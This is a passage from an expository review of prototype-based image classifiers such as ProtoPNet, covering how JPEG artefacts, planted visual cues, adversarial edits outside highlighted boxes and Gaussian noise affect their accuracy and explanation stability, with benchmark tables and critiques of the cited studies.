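An attacker who doesn't have the network's weights can still send it many slightly different images and watch how the output changes. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested such attacks on ProtoPNets that sort ballot bubbles into blank and filled. Judged by accuracy alone, the ProtoPNets were as vulnerable as ordinary networks, although printing and scanning the altered ballots undid nearly all the attacks that relied on repeated queries. The study attacked the predictions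 and did not measure the effect on the explanations. Displaying similarity scores might make the explanations easier to attack, because the attacker could see after every query whether the chosen match had become stronger.

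## What do JPEG artefacts do to the cited prototypes?

JPEG compression changes a photograph's pixels slightly, as an adversarial perturbation does, but the change isn't designed to mislead a network. JPEG is the most common format for digital photographs, so almost every large image collection contains such changes. Hoffmann and colleagues used them to test the other half of Equivalence 1, the claim that ProtoPNet gives two patches a high similarity score whenever they look similar to a person.

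### How JPEG changes a photograph

JPEG makes a file smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The encoder works in five steps.

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. It usually stores the colour values at a lower resolution, because people see fine detail mostly in brightness.
2. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
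3. It rewrites the 64 values in each block as 64 coefficients, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform. One coefficient gives the block's average brightness. Each of the others gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a slow gradient across the block to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The divisors are mostly larger for the finer patterns, so many of those coefficients become 0.
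5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To display the image, a program multiplies them by the same divisors and reverses the transform.

The quality setting scales the table of divisors. At quality 50, the standard table for brightness divides a block's average by 16 and its finest pattern by 99. At quality 20, the usual software makes these divisors 2.5 times as large, about 40 and 248. If the finest pattern in a block of feathers has a coefficient of 100, dividing it by 99 and rounding gives 1, which decodes to 99. Dividing it by 248 and rounding gives 0, so the pattern disappears at quality 20.

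The rounding also creates edges between blocks. The average coefficient is eight times the block's mean brightness, so with a divisor of 40 the mean can only take values 5 levels apart. A sky that darkens smoothly turns into 8-pixel squares with faint steps of 5 levels between them. The early layers of a convolutional network compare neighbouring pixels across the whole image, so they can easily detect a regular grid of steps or a lack of fine texture.

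### Compressing half of the species

Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 of the 200 bird species at random and compressed all their photographs at quality 20. They left the photographs of the other 100 species in the original JPEG format of CUB-200-2011, which has much weaker artefacts. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed collection, with the same backbones and settings as in Head on Stomach. They point out that a similar difference in compression could arise by accident when researchers collect the images of different classes from different sources.

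The test began with a photograph of a species from the compressed half, which the network had to classify correctly in compressed form. The test then compared the highest-scoring prototype's score on that version with the same prototype's score on the original photograph. In the examples, the compressed photograph, with its artefacts, produced a strong and sensible match, and the score dropped sharply on the original.

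To check whether compression changed the ranking of the prototypes or only lowered their scores, Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the 75 highest scores on a compressed photograph beside the scores of the same prototypes on the original, and then did the reverse. If every score had shrunk by the same factor, the user would still have seen the same prototypes. However, the top few prototypes generally did not stay at the top in either direction, so a user would have seen different training patches as the reasons for the decision.

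The evidence for the new ranking is three photographs, one for each backbone. The researchers also selected the examples of falling scores, and they do not report the average drop or how often the top prototype changed. The accuracies cover the whole test set, so they are much stronger evidence that something went wrong.

### What the accuracies reveal

Hoffmann and colleagues tested each network on the original test set, with no added compression, and on a version in which they had compressed the images of the same 100 species as in training. The table also gives the accuracy of the normally trained ProtoPNets from their Head on Stomach experiment.

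| Backbone | Normal training, original test set | Mixed training, altered test set | Mixed training, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 |

The photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both test sets, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from the 100 compressed species. If each half contains about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by about 71 percentage points with ResNet-18, 72 with ResNet-34 and 63 with VGG-19. The two ResNets would then have classified fewer than 30 per cent of these birds correctly without the artefacts.

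If the networks used compression as a sign of class, that would explain why all three did better on the altered test set than normally trained networks do on ordinary photographs, by 2.6 to 4.7 points. A network that detects strong artefacts can rule out 100 species without using any feature of the bird. When the artefacts are missing from a photograph of a species that was compressed in training, it rules out the half that includes the right answer. The networks had only seen blurred versions of these birds, which could explain why they failed to recognise sharp ones, but not why they gained accuracy on the altered set, since compression destroys detail and should have made the birds harder to identify. Hoffmann and colleagues do not say whether the wrong answers fell mostly among the uncompressed species, which would have been a direct check. They found that the gap between the two test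 sets nearly closed when they compressed training photographs of all species at random.

The explanation did not show the artefacts' influence. Each prototype of a species with compressed training photographs is the latent vector of a patch from one of those photographs, so it can encode the artefacts together with the bird's head. The user sees two heads side by side and assumes that the patches matched because the heads look alike. If removing the artefacts increases the distance between the cell's vector and the prototype from 0.1 to 0.5, the similarity score falls from 4.6 to 1.6, although the head in the photograph looks much the same.

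The explanation reports the scores faithfully, but a person cannot tell from it what the scores measure. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, the matches displayed for the compressed photographs looked right, and the problem appeared only when they gave the network a second version of the same photograph. This suggests that flaws are not easy to detect in bird images, although Hoffmann and colleagues say that they are and that they worry more about medicine.

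This experiment is a poor example of an explanation that changes while the class stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues required a correct classification only for the compressed version, and the accuracies show that the classifier misclassified most of the originals. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* lists the experiment as a test of stability, although it doesn't fit the paper's own definition of the term.

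The experiment does count against Equivalence 1, which concerns similarity, not class. One could object that quality 20 is fairly coarse. Hoffmann and colleagues call the artefacts almost unrecognisable, but someone who enlarges such a photograph can often see the blocks in a plain background. Even so, almost everyone would still say that the bird's head looks like a head.

### A yellow square on the stop signs

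Researchers call a network that relies on such an accidental cue a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) planted a visible cue to test whether ProtoPNet's prototypes would reveal it. If a network has learned an artefact, one would expect at least one prototype to show it, and the designer could then delete that prototype.

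Gautam and colleagues used photographs of American traffic signs in five classes. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class. The network recognised all the stop signs in the test set that had the square, but only 6.5 per cent of those without it. None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square. Two seemed to cover part of it, and these were the only ones whose removal lowered accuracy on signs with the square. Gautam and colleagues deleted both and then retrained the last layer. They repeated the experiment with the square on only half of the training signs.

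| Stop signs with the square in training | Test signs | Accuracy before deletion | After deleting two prototypes | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | With square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| All | Without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Half | With square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | Without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |

When every training sign had the square, deleting the two prototypes seemed to work only until the weights of the remaining eight were retrained. Retraining brought the accuracy on signs with the square back to 88.8 per cent, while the accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. Because retraining changes only these weights, the eight prototypes must already have carried information about the square, although their pictures did not show it.

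A malicious version of the experiment gave a similar result. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The trained network then recognised only 1.0 per cent of stop signs with the square, compared with 96.0 per cent of clean ones. One speed-limit prototype appeared to show the square. Deleting that prototype raised recognition of stop signs with the square to only 6.5 per cent, and after retraining it fell to 2.5 per cent.

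To see what the prototypes responded to, Gautam and colleagues traced each similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels. They call this method prototypical relevance propagation. In the network trained with the square on half of the signs, the resulting maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, strongly for seven and more weakly for three. The method also revealed a cue that nobody had planted, a photographer's watermark on 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures in a well-known collection of photographs. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's own map highlighted a corner containing both grass and the watermark, whereas the new map picked out the watermark's text.

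Since they could not remove the cue from the network, they proposed removing the affected photographs from the training set. They grouped the training images by their maps, and the best methods separated signs with the square from signs without it almost perfectly. This approach works only if the class also has some clean images. In the JPEG experiment, every photograph of a compressed species had the artefacts, so removing the affected photographs would have left no images of that species.

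JPEG artefacts are also harder to display than a yellow square. A more precise map can mark the square because it has a location, but compression affects the whole photograph, so a precise map of the bird's head would show the head without revealing the compression. A better way to find such a cue is to vary one property of the image and measure how the score changes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does this automatically for hue, texture, shape, contrast and saturation, and reports which of them matter to each prototype. It does not test compression, though that would be simple to add. Without such a test, a prototype that depended on lost detail might still show up as sensitive to texture.

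### How often does compression go with class in real data?

Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately split the species into two halves that could be perfectly distinguished by compression. Some datasets used to train detectors of AI-generated images have contained an equally strict division by accident. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes datasets in which all the real images are JPEG files and all the generated ones are in a lossless format. A detector can do well on such a dataset without learning anything about how generated images look. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used dataset, do learn from compression and image size. Removing these two biases made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression.

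The association between JPEG settings and class is far weaker in general collections of photographs. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured it with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with more classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression, although small differences in their training may have contributed.

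To isolate the cause, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the standard version with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigning one combination to each class. They varied the probability that an image received its class's combination instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each resulting version. As this probability rose, accuracy increased on test images compressed by the same rule and fell on the original test images, though the fall was noticeable only when the association was strong. Stojnić and colleagues thus found the same pattern as Hoffmann and colleagues, but on a far larger dataset and at several strengths of association. The results also suggest that a slight imbalance between sources does little harm to accuracy.

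ProtoPNet's backbone starts from ImageNet weights, so it may be somewhat sensitive to compression even before it is trained on bird images, although Stojnić and colleagues did not study prototypes. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) points out that every image carries traces of how it was taken and processed, and that researchers can control only a few of them. Designers therefore can't avoid this sensitivity by training on photographs without such traces.

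### Compressing images for a normally trained network

Most users face a different situation, in which compression was unrelated to class during training and someone later submits a heavily compressed photograph. Summaries of the JPEG experiment tend to blur this distinction. *The Co-12 Recipe* says that ProtoPNet gave drastically lower scores to the perturbed images, although in the JPEG experiment the low scores went to the originals. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, write that ProtoPNets struggle with compression artefacts in the input. That may be true, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test it, because they trained every network in the experiment on data in which compression revealed the class.

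Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on normally trained networks in *ProtoTTA*. They developed a way to adapt prototype networks to degraded images during use and, for comparison, tested the networks without adaptation on images with 13 kinds of damage at the highest of five severity levels. For JPEG, that level normally means quality 7, which is much coarser than the quality 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

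| Network | Images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | Dog breeds | 90.75 | 68.5 |
| ProtoPNet | Prostate tissue | 63.4 | 49.4 |

The losses of 14 to 22 points are substantial, but much smaller than the 63 to 72 points that the compressed species lost in the earlier JPEG experiment, even though the compression here was stronger. The comparison is rough because the networks and datasets differ, but it suggests that most of the earlier loss came from the link between compression and class, and that artefacts alone do moderate damage.

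These accuracy figures are weak evidence of what happens to the cited prototypes. Wherever the predicted class changed, some similarity scores must have changed too. But the figures don't measure changes in the prototypes for photographs that kept their class, which are the ones that matter for the stability of explanations. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how much the prototype scores changed, but averaged the results over all 13 kinds of damage, of which JPEG was one of the milder. A direct test would compress photographs at several quality settings, keep those whose predicted class stays the same, and count how often the top prototypes change. There seems to be no published result of this kind for JPEG alone.

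### Other formats and medical images

The compression experiments on prototype networks all used JPEG, and other formats leave different traces. JPEG 2000, for example, uses overlapping wavelets instead of separate blocks, so strong compression causes blur and ripples near edges rather than a grid. A network that had learned to detect the grid would not find it there, but a network could probably learn to use blur and ripples as a sign of class just as well. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images whose JPEG settings correlated with class also became better at detecting how an image had been resized and which make of camera had taken it. These networks had apparently learned to detect faint pixel traces in general.

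Hoffmann and colleagues worried most about medical images, where users are less able to judge whether two patches look alike. They suspected that the noise typical of magnetic resonance and ultrasound images would have similar effects, but did not test this. Abootorabi and colleagues have since found that strong compression lowers a ProtoPNet's accuracy on prostate tissue images, though the network classified less than two thirds of even the clean images correctly. *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification* (2023) tested ProtoPNets on kidney stone images with altered colours. Changes in hue reduced accuracy most, while moderate changes in brightness and saturation did little harm. JPEG leaves the average colour of a region roughly intact, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of compression.

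The networks failed so badly on birds because the damage was tied to the class. Neither study tied the damage to the diagnosis, but such a link could easily arise in medicine. Suppose a cancer centre sends compressed scans to a shared collection and a screening clinic, whose patients are mostly healthy, sends uncompressed ones. A prototype network trained on the collection could learn to treat compression as a sign of cancer while showing doctors a plausible patch of tissue. The network would score well on test scans from the same two places, which would hide the error. Comparing the prototypes it cites for one scan saved at two quality settings would reveal it.

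## Does the highlighted region contain what the match depends on?

ProtoPNet draws a box on the photograph to show where a prototype matched, but the match can also depend on pixels outside the box. The similarity score comes from one cell of the 7 by 7 feature grid, and that cell can depend on most or all of the photograph. The box can therefore mislead users, who will naturally assume that the match depends on the pixels inside it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem spatial misalignment and measures it by changing only the pixels outside the box.

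### How much of the photograph can affect one cell?

The receptive field of a cell is the set of pixels that can affect its value. A convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel computes each output from a 3 by 3 window of the layer below. After three such layers in a row, each output depends on 7 by 7 pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains. If a layer halves the grid, neighbouring cells then lie twice as far apart in the photograph, so each later kernel of a given width widens the field by twice as many pixels. A layer with a kernel of width k widens the field by (k − 1) × j pixels, where j is the spacing, in pixels, of the cells that enter the layer.

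VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has five blocks of 3 by 3 convolutions. Each block ends with a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 group of cells and so halves the grid's height and width.

| Block | Convolutions | Spacing of the cells entering the block | Width of the receptive field after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 52 |
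| 4 | 4 | 8 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 268 |

ProtoPNet's two extra layers have 1 by 1 kernels, so they do not widen the field. The field is 268 pixels wide, larger than the 224 by 224 photograph, so the central cell of the grid depends on every pixel. The field of a corner cell extends past the edge and covers only 150 by 150 pixels of the photograph, or 45 per cent of it. The average over all 49 cells is 70 per cent. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports the same figure for VGG-19, and an average of 100 per cent for most backbones used in such models. The same calculation for ResNet-34 gives a field 899 pixels wide, four times the width of the photograph, so every cell can depend on every pixel.

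By comparison, a cell's share of the grid is a square of 32 by 32 pixels, two per cent of the photograph.

These widths are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the influence of pixels tends towards a bell-shaped curve, strongest at the centre of the field, and that only a fraction of the field has a noticeable effect. In an ordinary photograph, a box around the centre could therefore contain most of what the match depends on. But an adversarial perturbation can combine weak influences from tens of thousands of pixels, so the size of the receptive field is not enough to determine how misleading the box is.

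### Is the box even in the right place?

Stretching the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph assumes that the upper left cell describes the upper left of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the stretching step doesn't check this. If a designer added a layer that swapped the grid's rows and columns, every similarity score and prediction could stay the same, but the box for a match in the upper right would appear in the lower left.

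Real backbones contain no such layer, and their cells tend to respond most to the pixels around their own position. But the stretched map can still be a poor guide to which pixels matter. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) tested this by deleting the pixels that the map marked as most important. In the example shown, the similarity score hardly changed. The image had no adversarial perturbation, so the problem also affects ordinary photographs.

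The box can also make a network look worse than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) used the bird outlines supplied with CUB-200-2011 to count the highlighted regions that barely touched a bird. The stretched map had wrongly placed many of these regions on the background, while methods that trace the score back to the pixels placed them on the bird. Those methods found more prototypes that did depend on the background in a ProtoPNet with VGG-19 than in one with ResNet-50, although VGG-19 has the smaller receptive field. Training determines which pixels within the receptive field a prototype depends on.

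*Keep the Faith* (2023) replaces the stretched map with Shapley values, which divide a score among the pixels by averaging each pixel's contribution over many combinations of the others. This method did more than a thousand times better than ProtoPNet's own map on a test of how quickly the score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed.

### Attacking everything except the box

Sacha and colleagues define the misalignment of a prototype p on a photograph x as

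Δ = max ‖sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄))‖,

where f(x) is the feature grid, sim(p, f(x)) is the prototype's activation map, and x̄ ranges over all versions of the photograph that differ from x only outside the highlighted region. If Δ is 0, nothing outside the region can affect the map.

This definition is too strict because it compares the whole map. Even if every cell depended only on its own 32 by 32 pixels, an edit to the sky would change the similarities of the sky cells and raise Δ above 0. The maximum is also impossible to compute exactly. The benchmark therefore attacks only the prototype's best match, and it uses PGD to search for a harmful edit instead of computing the maximum. It treats each test photograph as follows.

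1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity score on the photograph.
2. Draw the prototype's box in the usual way, but around all pixels above the 90th percentile of the enlarged activation map.
3. Run PGD for 40 rounds to lower the prototype's score, changing only the pixels outside the box.
4. Compute a new map and a new box.

Sacha and colleagues draw their box using the 90th percentile, which they attribute to the original ProtoPNet, but ProtoPNet uses the 95th. Their box is therefore larger than the one a ProtoPNet user sees and leaves the attack fewer pixels to change, which makes the test slightly easier for the networks.

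This attack edits everything outside the box to weaken the match, leaving the bird's head inside the box untouched. Head on Stomach is instead meant to create a strong match elsewhere.

### How large is a change of 0.4?

The benchmark limits the change in each round to 0.01 and the total change to 0.4. Over forty rounds, a value reaches the total limit only if it moves by the full 0.01 in the same direction every time. Sacha and colleagues do not say what scale the 0.4 is measured on or whether it applies to each colour value separately. The size of the allowed change depends heavily on both.

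- If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each one, a value may change by 102 of the usual 255 levels. That is almost 13 times the limit of Hoffmann and colleagues and would normally be obvious.
- Networks trained on ImageNet usually receive colour values divided by their standard deviation, about 0.225. If the limit applies after this step, it corresponds to about 23 levels, nearly three times the limit of Hoffmann and colleagues. Such a change could be visible in a plain sky.
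- If 0.4 limits the length of the whole perturbation, treated as one long vector, the average change is well below one level, and nobody could see it.

Limits on single values are more common with PGD, so the last reading is the least likely. Sacha and colleagues wanted to avoid "altering the input image too much", but they did not measure whether people notice the changes.

Whether the edits are visible matters less here than it did for Head on Stomach. If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, the score would stay the same even if the rest of the photograph were painted green. The benchmark can therefore use visible edits to reveal misalignment, but it does not measure how far an invisible edit could move the box.

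### Four measures of the damage

**Location change** is one minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 80 by 80 pixels moves 40 pixels to the right, the old and new boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 9,600, so the overlap is one third and the location change is 67 per cent. Location change is 100 per cent when the boxes don't overlap at all, and it is above 0 even when a box only grows or shrinks.

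**Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest similarity score falls. If the score falls from 4.0 to 3.0, the activation change is 25 per cent.

**Rank change** counts how many more prototypes of other species score higher than the attacked prototype after the edit. Suppose a sparrow's head prototype starts with the highest score, 4.0. The attack lowers it to 3.0, and five prototypes of other species now score between 3.1 and 3.6, so the rank change is 5. Prototypes of the sparrow's own species do not count, so the user could see a new top prototype even if the rank change is 0.

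**Accuracy change** is the difference in accuracy between the original and the altered photographs, in percentage points. If a network classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly before the attack and 72 after it, the change is 8 points. The predicted class must have changed for at least eight photographs, and possibly for more, since some wrong predictions may have become right.

### Results for four models

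Sacha and colleagues trained each of four models three times on CUB-200-2011, with a ResNet-34 backbone, and averaged the results. The values below are for the standard models, without the training methods that the paper proposes as a remedy.

| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change (places) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
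| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 | 12.1 |

They conclude that ProtoPNet is the most susceptible model on every measure except location, and TesNet the least susceptible. The activation results support this. ProtoPNet also has the largest rank change, but the difference between it and ProtoTree is much smaller than the variation between training runs. However, ProtoTree loses the most accuracy and ProtoPool the least. ProtoTree possibly loses the most because weakening one match near the top of its decision tree can redirect the whole decision.

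The location figures are averages, so very different behaviour could produce them. ProtoPNet's 24.0 per cent would result if every box of 80 by 80 pixels slid sideways by 11 pixels, which a user would hardly notice. It would also result if 24 per cent of the boxes jumped to a completely different place and the others stayed in place.

Rank changes are hard to compare across models because the models have different numbers of prototypes. ProtoPNet starts with 2,000, so a fall of 13.5 places is less than one per cent of the list. ProtoPool's standard version has 202, so a fall of 4.5 places is over two per cent. But the number of places matters more than the percentage to a user who sees only the top few prototypes, because a prototype that falls 13 places will usually disappear from the explanation.

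The results do not separate photographs whose predicted class changed from those whose class stayed the same. At least 8.2 per cent of ProtoPNet's predictions changed, and the averages for location, activation and rank include these cases. They are probably a minority, but the table cannot show how much the explanation changes when the predicted class stays the same.

On photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's activation change was 28.4 per cent and TesNet's was 1.8, so the large gap between them is not limited to birds. Ma and colleagues later ran the benchmark on ProtoViT and found an activation change of 2.9 per cent and a rank change of 1.3. They also reprint the earlier results, but their row for ProtoTree repeats ProtoPNet's values except for location. ProtoViT's transformer backbone mixes information from all patches of the image, so its low values show that a cell can receive information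 from the whole photograph and still be fairly hard to disturb from outside the box.

A comparison of backbones suggests that the receptive field does matter. When Sacha and colleagues replaced ResNet-34 with VGG-16, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent, its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2 places and its location change from 24.0 to 17.9 per cent. They think the narrower receptive field is the likely reason. By the calculation used above for VGG-19, a cell of VGG-16 covers just over half of the photograph on average. But the two backbones differ in other ways too, and ProtoPNet still lost 6.1 points of accuracy with VGG-16. (The paper prints 4.8, which does not match its own figures of 71.0 per cent before the attack and 64.9 after it.)

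### Is it wrong for a match to depend on its surroundings?

The surroundings of a highlighted region can be good evidence. A grey and white head is more likely to belong to a gull if there is sea behind it, and a blurred beak is easier to recognise when the rest of the face is visible. The area outside the box also contains most of the bird, particularly in ProtoPNet's cropped photographs. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), as quoted by the deep learning website AI Summer, reports that classification accuracy rises with the logarithm of receptive field size. This suggests that recognition needs large fields but gains less and less from enlarging them. A network that ignored everything outside a small box might well be a worse classifier.

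Even when the predicted class is correct and the use of context is sensible, the box can leave out part of the evidence. A user who sees a box around a gull's head next to a training image of another gull's head will conclude that the two heads match. If the score also depends on the sea, the user will trust the match too much when the same bird stands in a car park, and won't be able to tell why the score is lower there.

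The benchmark does not measure how much the highlighted region leaves out on an ordinary photograph. ProtoPNet's activation change of 23.7 per cent does not mean that 23.7 per cent of the score normally comes from outside that region. PGD's edits may not resemble any natural background, and a natural change of scene might have far less effect.

A more direct test would put the same bird in front of different natural backgrounds and record how the scores change. Ma and colleagues show a few photographs with altered backgrounds in which ProtoViT's prototypes match roughly the same places as before. They take this as a sign that its matches are better aligned than those of convolutional models. A few examples cannot establish that, and a match's score can change even when its box stays in place.

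## How stable are the explanations under ordinary noise, and how is that measured?

Nearly all photographs contain some noise, such as the grain that a camera sensor produces in dim light, but few contain an adversarial perturbation. Researchers imitate this grain with Gaussian noise, adding to every colour value a separate random number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, used this noise to measure how often a prototype moves to a different part of the bird.

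### The stability score, step by step

Huang and colleagues compute the score using the body-part labels of CUB-200-2011. The labels cover 15 kinds of part, including the back, the breast and the eyes, and each label is a single point on the photograph.

1. Take a prototype and a test photograph of its own species. Enlarge the prototype's activation map to the size of the photograph and find the peak.
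2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak.
3. List the labelled parts whose points lie inside the box.
4. Add noise to the photograph and repeat the first three steps.
5. Record a 1 if the two lists are identical and a 0 if they differ in any way.
6. Average the results over all test photographs of the species, then over all prototypes.

As a formula,

stability = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σₓ 1[oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)],

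where M is the number of prototypes, Iⱼ is the set of test photographs x of prototype j's species, ξ is the noise, and oⱼ(x) is the list of parts in the box, written as 15 zeros and ones. The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 if the two lists agree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a head prototype gives these results on five photographs:

| Photograph | Parts in the box, clean | Parts in the box, after noise | Result |
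|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, eye, crown | beak, eye, crown | 1 |
| 2 | beak, eye, throat | beak, eye, throat | 1 |
| 3 | beak, eye, crown | belly, leg | 0 |
| 4 | beak, eye, crown | beak, eye | 0 |
| 5 | wing | wing | 1 |

The prototype's stability is 3/5, or 60 per cent. If the network had only one other prototype, with a stability of 80 per cent, the network's score would be 70 per cent.

The comparison is coarse. In the example, photographs 3 and 4 both count as complete failures, although the match jumped from the head to the belly in photograph 3, while in photograph 4 the box only slid a few pixels and lost the crown's label. Photograph 5 counts as a success, although a head prototype should not match a wing. The formula also passes a box that contains no labelled part before or after the noise, because two empty lists are identical, so a prototype that jumps from a branch to the sky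 would count as stable.

### Stability is different from consistency

Huang and colleagues define a second measure, the consistency score, which uses only clean photographs. For each prototype, they calculate how often each body part falls inside the box across the test photographs of the species. They call the prototype consistent if at least one part falls inside the box in at least 80 per cent of those photographs. The network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent.

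The head prototype in the example is just consistent enough to pass, since its box contains the beak in four of the five clean photographs, even though noise displaced it twice. A prototype can also be stable but inconsistent. For example, one that responds to white feathers might match the throat of one bird and the belly of the next, and stay in place on both when noise is added.

The consistency score also counts only prototypes that meet a threshold. A prototype that finds the beak on 79 per cent of the photographs adds nothing to it, whereas one that keeps its parts on 79 per cent of them adds 0.79 to the sum behind the stability score. A model can therefore have a low consistency score even if many of its prototypes narrowly missed the threshold.

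### Scores under Gaussian noise

Huang and colleagues tested five earlier models with noise of σ = 0.2. One of them, Deformable ProtoPNet, builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another. The ranges cover five backbones (ResNet-34, ResNet-152, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161), and all values are percentages.

| Model | Stability, ResNet-34 | Stability, all backbones | Consistency, all backbones |
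|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 19.8–28.9 | 10.0–21.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 53.8–60.4 | 15.1–31.6 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 55.3–62.7 | 32.4–48.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 53.5–64.7 | 39.9–61.4 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 58.2–67.5 | 46.8–63.1 |

In ProtoPNet, noise changed the parts in the box in 40 to 46 per cent of cases. How serious this is depends on how strong the noise was, and the main text of the paper does not give the scale of σ. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the typical change is 51 of 255 levels, which looks like heavy grain. If Huang and colleagues added the noise after the usual ImageNet scaling, the typical change is about 11 levels, closer to the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

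The ProtoPNet result also helps to interpret Hoffmann and colleagues' Head on Stomach attack. If each of five prototypes independently had a 53.8 per cent chance of keeping its parts, at least one would move on 95 per cent of photographs (1 − 0.538⁵). With the same backbone, the attack displaced at least one of the five strongest matches on 93.0 per cent of photographs. The comparison is loose because the strongest matches may be harder to displace than average ones, matches on the same photograph probably tend to move together, and the Gaussian noise was larger than the attack's invisible changes. Still, it suggests that displacing at least one of five matches on a high proportion of photographs is weak evidence of a powerful attack.

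ProtoTree's very low score should be read with some caution. The formula assigns each prototype to one species, but ProtoTree's prototypes don't belong to any species and ProtoPool's can belong to several. The scores of these two models must therefore depend partly on which photographs the researchers chose for each prototype.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally more consistent and stable, but their results support the stability claim only weakly. With ResNet-152, Deformable ProtoPNet was four points more accurate than ProtoPNet but three points less stable. ProtoTree is a clearer exception. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, its accuracy was 82.2 per cent and its stability 18.4. Combining five such trees raised accuracy to 87.2 per cent but stability only to 18.5.

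They also computed the stability score with adversarial noise, using PGD to disturb the prototypes' activation maps, and report that the results are consistent with those for random noise. This presumably means that the models compare with each other in much the same way under both kinds of noise, though their matches may remain unchanged more often under one kind than the other.

Later models have higher scores. Huang and colleagues' own network, a revised ProtoPNet, scored between 63.5 and 72.1 per cent on the same five backbones. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split the final layer of an ordinary trained network into prototypes and reached 82.8 per cent with DenseNet-121, but only 56.9 with VGG-19, below ProtoPNet's 60.4. Their comparison table includes only the basic version of Huang and colleagues' network, without the two modules that raised its scores.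 Against the full version, their method's advantage with ResNet-34 shrinks from 13.2 points to 7.4, and with VGG-19 the full version scores higher. Tan and colleagues also used three prototypes per species, whereas ProtoPNet has ten, so the two averages cover different sets of parts.

### Seven mild changes at once

Real photographs vary in more than noise, so Schlinge and colleagues changed seven properties of each test image at once. They raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5 per cent each, shifted the hue slightly, added 5 per cent noise, blurred the image with a 3 by 3 kernel and compressed it as a JPEG at quality 90. They tested ProtoPNet, a pruned version of it, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with a ResNet-50 backbone. Because they made all the changes together, their results cannot show which ones caused the damage.

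They followed only the five highest-scoring prototypes on each image, which is closer to what a user sees than an average over every prototype of the species. Their measures extend those of Sacha and colleagues and need no part labels:

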